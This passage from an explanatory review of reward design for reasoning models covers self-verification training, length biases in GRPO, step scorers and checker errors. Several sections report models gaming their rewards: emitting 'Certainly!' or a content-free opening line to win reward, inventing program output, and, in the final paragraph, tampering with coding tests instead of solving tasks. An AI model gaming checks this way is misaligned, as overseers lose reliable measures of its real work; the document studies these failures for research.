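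For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RISE raised the accuracy of these predictions to 74.5%, compared with 26.8% after ordinary reward training. The model's problem-solving improved much less. The 74.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because small models fail most competition problems, so a model that always predicted failure would be right on most of them without checking anything.

Training a model to solve problems and check its solutions at the same time can also create a loophole. *V1* (2026) trains a model to compare pairs of its own solutions and warns that the model may start producing empty or obviously wrong ones because they are easy to judge. This can happen when the training pairs include two wrong solutions, because the model gets a high checking reward for rejecting both.

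### Learning to check and learning to solve

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes, one only to solve mathematics problems and the other only to judge its own solutions. They trained both with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The checking data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would be correct only half the time.

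In the smallest model, learning to solve did not improve self-checking. The more surprising result is that learning to check did improve solving. The table shows average accuracy and response length on six mathematics tests, and how well each model judged solutions written by another model:

| Model | Training | Solving | Tokens per response | Judging another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
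| 1.5B | To solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | To check | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | To solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | To check | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | To solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | To check | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The first half of the finding is weaker for the largest model. Before training, it correctly judged 64.5% of the other model's solutions. Training it to solve problems raised that share by 4.4 percentage points, almost as much as training it to check solutions did. The gap between the two skills may therefore shrink as models get bigger, although judging another model's work differs somewhat from judging its own.

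For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training to check also didn't have to help much to be "as good as training to solve", because training to solve hardly helped. By majority vote on MATH-500, the model scored 52.2% before either kind of training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to check.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check reached nearly the same average accuracy with about a quarter of the tokens, a result that is harder to explain away. Chen and colleagues think its responses are shorter because it checks only when something looks wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions for 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to check recovered much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve recovered only slightly more often. This is good evidence of real error correction,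 though the errors were GPT-4.1's rather than the model's own.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 40.3%, whereas mixing both tasks into every step lowered it to 37.2%. All these experiments used Qwen2.5 and mathematics, so they don't show whether the effect holds for other models or subjects.

### Rewarding an honest assessment of a proof

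A mathematical proof has no final number for a program to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and assess them. When the researchers asked an earlier model to do both in one response, it tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

They began by training that checker, itself a language model. Experts gave sample proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The checker had to list a proof's problems and predict its score, and it earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the experts' score.

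This let a checker earn reward for giving a bad proof the right low score even if the problems it listed were made up. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, then multiplied the first checker's reward by that verdict. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the quality ratings came from the second checker, and the first had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may reflect what the second checker rates highly rather than better analysis.

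The proof-writing model then had to follow each proof with its own assessment. Its reward, provided it used the right format, was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of analysis)

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's score for its proof and the checker's. If the written analysis gets full marks for quality, the possible rewards include:

| Checker's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
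|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward is always higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, but a good proof earns far more than an honest account of a bad one. Unlike with SCoRe's bonus, the model can never increase this reward by failing first and then correcting itself. It scores highest by finding problems while it can still fix them, then reporting any that remain.

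As the model's proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the checker needed new training examples. DeepSeek had the checker analyse each new proof many times, then used further assessments to confirm any problems it reported. If enough analyses were confirmed, the proof received the lowest score among them. If no problems were confirmed, it received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels, which brings the method close to a model grading itself.

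The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the final proofs. The model first wrote 64 proofs for each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. The results reflect the whole system and a lot of computing power, so they can't show how much the honesty reward contributed.

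### How often reflection changes a wrong answer to a right one

Most reasoning models learn without a special reward for correction. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reflection achieves in these models. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, and used another model to find every point where a response reached a possible answer. In a sample of 100 responses, human reviewers agreed with 94% of the answers that model picked out.

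Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These percentages understate how often the models corrected their errors, because most first answers were already right. In another of the study's experiments, a program stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The full responses had therefore fixed about a fifth of the wrong first answers, after subtracting any right ones they spoiled. That is useful, though most of the errors remained. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

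Reward training did little to improve this kind of correction. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already learned to reflect from other models' responses, so the comparison doesn't show how reward affects a model that rarely reflects. It also excludes errors that a model fixes before it first states an answer.

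Training on examples of successful correction didn't help either. The researchers varied the share of training responses that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%, and the chance of moving from a wrong answer to a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that training on examples of corrections was not enough to teach models to make them.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they can't or because they don't try. The test places an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, then lets the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own response:

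blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own output instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could fix many of these errors but usually continued without correcting them. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

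Training on 5,306 reasoning examples also cut one Llama model's blind spot by 76%, even though the test was mostly mathematics and almost none of the examples were. Imitation can therefore teach a model to react to an obvious error in its own text. That is easier than finding mistakes the model has just failed to notice, which was Kumar and colleagues' goal.

Every answer in Tsui's test contains a known error, which explains why inserting "Wait" helped here but did nothing or made answers worse in the other experiments. Doubt is always justified in this test, and the model cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. The answer key gave models the same advantage in the studies Huang and colleagues criticised.

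Results on natural mistakes were much weaker. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A habit of checking could have fixed the errors they caught. A better prompt or more time might also fix some of the others, but many probably require a model that understands the problem better.

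## Rewarding length, steps and style

A reward for self-correction targets the ability researchers want, but designers can also reward features that usually accompany good reasoning and are easier to measure, such as length, plausible steps or a tidy format. A model may then learn to produce these features without reasoning well. GRPO can cause this with length even when designers don't intend it, because it treats long and short answers differently.

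### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to think. Liu and colleagues, who had found self-reflection in R1-Zero's base model, pointed out that the algorithm may have contributed. GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group. If rollout i has |o_i| tokens, the push on each token is therefore proportional to

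A_i / |o_i|

If half the answers in a group are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. A wrong answer of 500 tokens then gets −0.002 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens gets −0.0002. Training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly, although both answers are equally wrong.

Suppose a response has already gone wrong, and the model can either stop at 500 tokens or continue to 5,000. Without the division by length, training discourages both choices equally, so the model learns no preference. With the division, training discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, so the model learns to continue when a response has gone wrong. When a response is sure to be right, the division teaches the model to stop early.

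These two effects partly offset each other. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this is why the bias has little effect on GRPO, and that it has a stronger effect on GSPO, a later algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses. The bias can also favour short responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to report the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to score well, so dividing by length pushed the model to report fewer objects.

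Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), makes the push on each token proportional to

(r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / C

where C is a constant, such as the maximum response length. Every wrong answer to a question now gets the same push per token, whatever its length. The formula also drops the division by the standard deviation, as OLMo 3's training did.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its responses grew longer at first in both cases. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while with Dr. GRPO they levelled off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the tests substantially shorter, at similar accuracy. The same division by length appeared in all five open-source versions of PPO that the researchers checked, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO. Since responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, the bias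 can't explain all such growth, and we can't tell from DeepSeek's single run how much it contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's responses.

Responses can also lengthen because a model is reverting to its earlier behavior. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and saw its responses shorten, then lengthen again, though never beyond the length of the base model's. As they lengthened, the model became more similar to the base model overall, possibly because of the KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, with no clear increase in words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

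Averaging over all the tokens in a group also removes GRPO's bias, but it introduces another. If wrong answers are twice as long as right ones, the updates that discourage wrong answers get twice the weight of those that encourage right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared this method with GRPO's usual rule on four combinations of model and training set. Averaging over all tokens gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four, but GRPO's usual rule gave higher final accuracy in three. Most of the gaps were about a point or less. Averaging right and wrong answers separately gave the best final accuracy in three of the four. The choice takes one line of code, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that many people make it without knowing.

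### Rewarding longer thinking

Yeo and colleagues also tried to control length directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write long solutions in the style of QwQ, then rewarded correct answers. Responses grew until many hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens without finishing, and training accuracy fell, at times to nearly zero.

Their replacement, the *cosine reward*, varies smoothly with length and follows three rules. Right answers earn more than wrong ones, short right answers earn more than long right ones, and long wrong answers lose less than short wrong ones. The last two rules resemble preferences that GRPO's division introduces by accident, but here the researchers chose them so that the model would think longer when it was unlikely to be right. They also penalized answers that reached the length limit.

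This kept answer length and accuracy steadier in the Llama model. Reversing the second rule, so that longer correct answers received more reward, made answers much longer.

With enough training, the model began repeating itself as an easier way to lengthen its answers to hard questions. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The researchers added a penalty for repeated phrases, which worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens themselves. Responses became shorter and test scores improved. The penalty had to be stronger when accuracy was low, because more wrong answers meant more pressure to write at length. The penalty wouldn't catch a model that padded its answers without repeating phrases.

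Every training run also needs a rule for answers that reach the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that treating them as failures can punish sound reasoning just for being unfinished. The researchers first left such answers out of the update. They then added a gradual penalty, with a target of 16,384 tokens and a limit of 20,480. Between those lengths, an answer of L tokens receives

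(16,384 − L) / 4,096

At 18,432 tokens the penalty is −0.5. A right answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of that length still earns 0.5. The researchers added their changes to GRPO one at a time and tested Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out cut-off answers | 36% |
| + looser upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
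| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + replacing groups with identical rewards | 50% |

Half of the 20-point improvement came from the three changes related to length, although adding them in another order might have divided the gains differently. According to *Checking the Checkers*, another study found that leaving out cut-off answers helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long.

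### Rewarding brevity

Long responses take more time and money to generate, so more recent work often rewards short ones. A simple length penalty can reduce accuracy even without reward hacking. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.005 for every token. After 50 steps, its average response to grade-school problems fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

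On those test figures, the model's average reward rose from about 0.15 (0.539 − 0.392) to about 0.21 (0.356 − 0.147), because the length penalty fell by more than accuracy did. The designers had set the reward for a right answer equal to the penalty for 200 tokens, and at that rate the model gained reward by giving up accuracy for shorter answers.

A bonus only for short right answers seems safer, because a wrong answer then earns nothing by being short. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, which began at 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per response. Some runs also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, with different weights:

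| Weight on the length of wrong answers | After 400 steps | After 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| None, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

After 400 steps, every run had shortened the responses with little loss of accuracy, some by half. By the end, four of the five runs had collapsed, including the one that gave the smallest weight to the length term for wrong answers. Even that weight could plausibly cause a collapse, because when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, only length separates their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference. But the paper's formula and its explanation disagree about whether the term favoured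 long or short wrong answers, so the cause is unclear. One of the two runs without the term also collapsed.

Lee and colleagues give the length bonus only to correct answers, set it relative to the model's recent response lengths, and reduce it when accuracy drops. This shortened responses on MATH-500 by 62% and kept accuracy close to the original.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, got good results from a blunt rule that gives no reward to any answer over a fixed length. They applied a limit of 4,000 tokens to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. At first, all 16 rollouts for nearly half the questions received no reward, mostly because they were too long. Ordinary GRPO shortened the responses but lowered accuracy.

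The NVIDIA team attributed the loss of accuracy to the training algorithm rather than the length limit. They scaled advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group, discarded groups in which every response received the same reward, and loosened the upper clipping limit, which had mostly been restricting words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Responses became over 70% shorter and accuracy recovered fully. The model therefore didn't need most of the original text to reach the right answer, though this may apply only to models that learned their long style by imitation.

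### Scoring each step

A *process reward* scores individual reasoning steps instead of the final answer. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a language model trained to judge whether a step is correct or likely to lead to a correct answer.

Step scores could solve two problems with answer-only rewards. They can separate good steps from bad ones when every answer in a group is wrong, and they can penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. The first problem is common. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned no reward on 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of problems in DAPO's harder collection. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

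Step scorers make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems using only a step scorer's judgement as the reward. With a scorer called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the solutions' average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) depended on wording. The other 57% may not have reflected better reasoning, since accuracy had barely changed. Skywork may also have been rewarding elaborate but incorrect mathematics.

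A second scorer, from the Qwen team, failed differently. It looks for the first mistake, so each solution received the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the model was earning a perfect score by answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

Tests on fixed text had not predicted these failures. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the scores from either scorer, and a direct search for words that would inflate the Qwen scorer's scores had little success. The training test was harsh, because a model this small has little chance of solving AIME problems. But it still shows that a model can earn high step scores while getting almost no answers right.

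### Step rewards against answer rewards

Agrawal and colleagues compared the options on easier material, training two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school and competition problems. These are averages of their results on six mathematics tests:

| Reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Steps only, combined into one score | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Steps only, credited separately | 21.7% | – |
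| Answer, with step scores when every answer is wrong | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Rewarding step scores alone worked worse than rewarding answers alone, and far worse for the smaller model when the step scores were multiplied together into a single score. VeriGate, which uses step scores only as a fallback, worked best. It credits each step for its own quality and for the quality of the steps that follow.

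The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12% over answer-only training, but these are averages of the relative improvements on each test. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. For the smaller model, Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of that improvement without any step scores, reaching 26.6%.

The researchers also scored solutions with another step scorer, one not used in training. The model trained on combined step scores had mostly learned to write solutions that the training scorer rated highly. Its solutions averaged 0.51 with that scorer and 0.03 with the other. VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14.

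*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also found that rewarding steps works best when answers are rewarded too. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, rewarding steps alone gave an average score of 40.9% on six tests, below the original model's 42.3%. Rewarding both steps and answers gave 45.7%. Adding a length penalty that varied from step to step raised this to 46.5%, with responses 56% shorter than the original model's. Rewarding answers alone gave 42.6%, but that run had its own length penalty, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

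Grading a model's visible reasoning can make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, because training then favors reasoning that the grader scores highly.

### When a better format looks like better reasoning

Some rewards for style, such as DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, do what their designers intend. Format rewards are also useful, because a checker has to find an answer before marking it. But they can make progress in reasoning look larger than it is.

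Most of the measured gain in Du and colleagues' short run came from putting answers in the required format. Formatting can also inflate the total reward during training. R1-Zero's reward weighted correctness and format equally. If each earns 1 point, perfect formatting can add up to a full point per response with no change in correctness.

In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, rewarding a model for putting any answer in the required box raised its MATH-500 score nearly half as much as rewarding it for correct answers did.

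The prompt can create a similar illusion even without a format reward. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three kinds of text around the question, rewarding only correct answers. Given suitable training questions, all three versions reached about 40% on average across five mathematics tests, but they started from very different scores:

| Text around the question | Before training | Apparent gain |
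|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero template | 7.9% | About 32 points |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | About 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | About 7 points |

Most of the fivefold improvement in the first row came from restoring performance that the unfamiliar template had suppressed, so reporting that row alone would exaggerate the benefit of reinforcement learning. With Qwen's own template, training on grade-school problems gave the best results, nearly doubling accuracy on the much harder tests. Problems that easy are unlikely to have taught the model the mathematics it needed, so training probably made it more reliable at using what it already knew.

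*Checking the Checkers* recommends that researchers report the result of rewarding format alone alongside the result of rewarding correct answers. The difference between the two is a better estimate of what rewarding correctness added than the second result alone.

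## Errors in the checker and what training does with them

A reward given only for correct answers still depends on a program that decides which answers are correct, and that program makes mistakes. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of these errors and concludes that how often they occur matters less than whether a model can learn to cause them.

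### What each kind of checker gets wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject right ones in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are right, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of the right ones. On general science questions they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Acceptance rates depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers after those answers were rewritten. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small proportional error.

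Unit tests tend to err the other way, since a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. Expanding the tests for HumanEval 80-fold lowered models' pass@k by as much as 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Having a language model write better tests is not a safe fix, because the new tests were defective and rejected the correct repair 61.9% of the time. Even Lean, which checks formal proofs, confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement matches the original problem.

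Language models that act as judges are usually too lenient. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges approve a response containing only a colon. Zhao and colleagues tested judges with single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. In another test, a panel of nine frontier models was equivalent to only about two independent votes because the models' errors overlapped so much.

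Nearly all these rates were measured on fixed sets of responses, but a model's responses change during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject right answers more often as the model being trained gets stronger. Model-based checkers did better on fixed data but were easier to exploit during training. An average rate can also hide errors on the hardest problems, where they matter most. One checker in the review, which worked without an answer key, rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter.

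### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker errs at random, accepting a wrong answer with probability a and rejecting a right one with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 20% of right ones (b), right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Suppose a quarter of the answers are right. The average reward is then 0.275, and subtracting it leaves +0.525 for right answers and −0.175 for wrong ones. A perfect checker would give +0.75 and −0.25. The errors therefore shrink both values to 70% of their full size but don't change their signs, so training still favors right answers over wrong ones.

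Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how checker errors affect a long training run. If 1 − a − b is positive, right answers become more common. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. In their simplified model, any positive value eventually eliminates wrong answers, so random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with planted errors, and learning reversed when the value crossed zero.

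GRPO complicates this by dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is then

(1 − a − b) / σ

The errors themselves change σ, and the size of that effect depends on how hard the question is. For large groups, the formula gives these gaps:

| Checker's errors | 2% of answers right | 50% right | 98% right |
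|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.14 | 2.00 | 7.14 |
| Rejects 30% of right answers | 5.96 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong answers | 1.51 | 1.47 | 5.96 |

The value of 1 − a − b is 0.7 in both of the last two rows, but false positives do the most harm on hard questions and false negatives on easy ones. If the model almost never solves a question, a checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers gives about 94% of its rewards to wrong answers. When a checker instead rejects 30% of right answers, most of the answers it penalizes on a question the model nearly always solves are right. False positives look like the worse problem, since a model has most to learn from hard questions. The programming experiments support this. With 1 − a − b at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

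Those scores also show a limit of the theory. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse model. A KL penalty adds to the harm, because random errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that training then settles at a worse point than it would with correct rewards. Its experiments used a fixed training length, a KL penalty and no clipping, and random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. A short test suggested that restoring clipping would recover about 6 points, so the set-up explains part of the drop.

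### Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that models can learn despite wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of the problems reversed, the MATH-500 score still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards, although the training signal had only 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its full strength. With 50% reversed, the same formula gives a signal of zero, and training failed.

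The climb from 5% makes this result look more impressive than it is. The same base model did far better on SimpleRL-Zoo's mathematics tests before any training, so its starting score of 5% on MATH-500 probably reflects an unsuitable prompt or answer format more than an inability to do the mathematics. Another experiment by Lv and colleagues supports this. They rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" instead of checking answers, and the score peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Checking answers therefore added only 5.6 points to the peak score, and only 1.8 points when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. These figures are peaks from individual runs, so the comparison is rough, but reversing the rewards seems to have removed most of the benefit of checking.

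Llama-3.1-8B was far more fragile. Its MATH-500 score dropped to zero when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is well above zero. The formula describes only the average training update, and a model that seldom succeeds may collapse before the errors average out.

How the errors cluster also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they thought reversing individual rewards would do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found nearly the opposite on programming problems, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the run without errors.

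Mistakes in a real answer key are unlikely to be random. Zhu and Kang, also covered in the review, replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model itself had given. This lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when they did it for 10% of the questions and by 9.8 points when they did it for all of them. Such data is hard to get right, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in one set were correct.

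### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error favours no particular behaviour. But if a checker accepts any response that contains a certain word, writing the word becomes a way to earn reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by planting them in a perfect checker. They trained two models for up to 500 steps to add and subtract strings of three to six decimal numbers, then measured true accuracy:

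| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When "Certainly" earned a reward, Qwen opened with "Certainly!" and then did the arithmetic much as before. Soon nearly every response earned 1, so the rewards within each group were identical and learning stopped. Qwen ended not far above its starting ability, since the untrained model already scored 53.3% at a lower temperature.

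Along with the word "python", the model picked up a worse habit of writing something like a Python program and then inventing its output. Asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it answered −33.0534 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced this habit at the expense of the ordinary working that led to right answers.

To find out what separates these cases, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time rewarding a different three-token phrase. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it and what they call its *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage of responses that contain the phrase, calculated with the true reward, so it is positive if those responses are right more often than others. Four of the runs show the pattern:

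| Rewarded phrase | Used before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A checker that rewards any answer containing a certain phrase is dangerous when the phrase is common and tends to appear in wrong answers. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rewarding phrases that tend to appear in right answers led to a plateau. The model never started using "let me verify", although writing it would have guaranteed a reward.

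The earlier calculation, in which such a trick quickly took over, assumed that ordinary answers would not improve. In these runs they improved quickly, and once they are right 90% of the time, a trick that guarantees reward has little advantage over them. A rare phrase that tends to appear in poor answers probably won't spread before that happens.

The same race would explain why an unreliable trigger does less harm. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Ordinary answers can eventually earn an average reward above 0.5 or even 0.8, but never above the 1 that a fully reliable trigger earns. *Checking the Checkers* instead attributes the result to a low conditional advantage. That can't be right under the paper's definition of the term, because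 the true reward doesn't depend on how often the flawed checker gives the false one.

The "python" error that ruined these two models had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training.

A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the models will do after training. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, yet the models ended up worse. A checker that rejected every answer in English began by rejecting almost all right answers, but it only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused errors in the program that identified the language. The main results held across three seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, though always on the same arithmetic task.

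### Exploits that nobody planted

Ordinary checkers have failed in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to reward stock openings, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu used a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on MATH problems. Five of their ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance evidently affects whether a model finds an exploit.

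DeepSeek had trouble with R1's reward for helpfulness, despite efforts to make it robust. The researchers trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times in random order, and the researchers kept only the clear preferences. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not just learn to favor long ones. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* still shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. The researchers call this reward hacking. The graph alone doesn't prove it, because training a model to be more helpful in conversation could also weaken its programming even if the reward had no flaw. Human ratings of the same responses would help to settle the question. In either case, anyone who watched only the reward would have missed the decline in programming performance.

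Khalifa and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where a model could tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to tamper, and their real performance stopped improving. Six other models had first learned from written solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of these six, both from the Qwen family, began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. A small share of bad examples can thus lead a model to its first successful tampering, which reward then reinforces.

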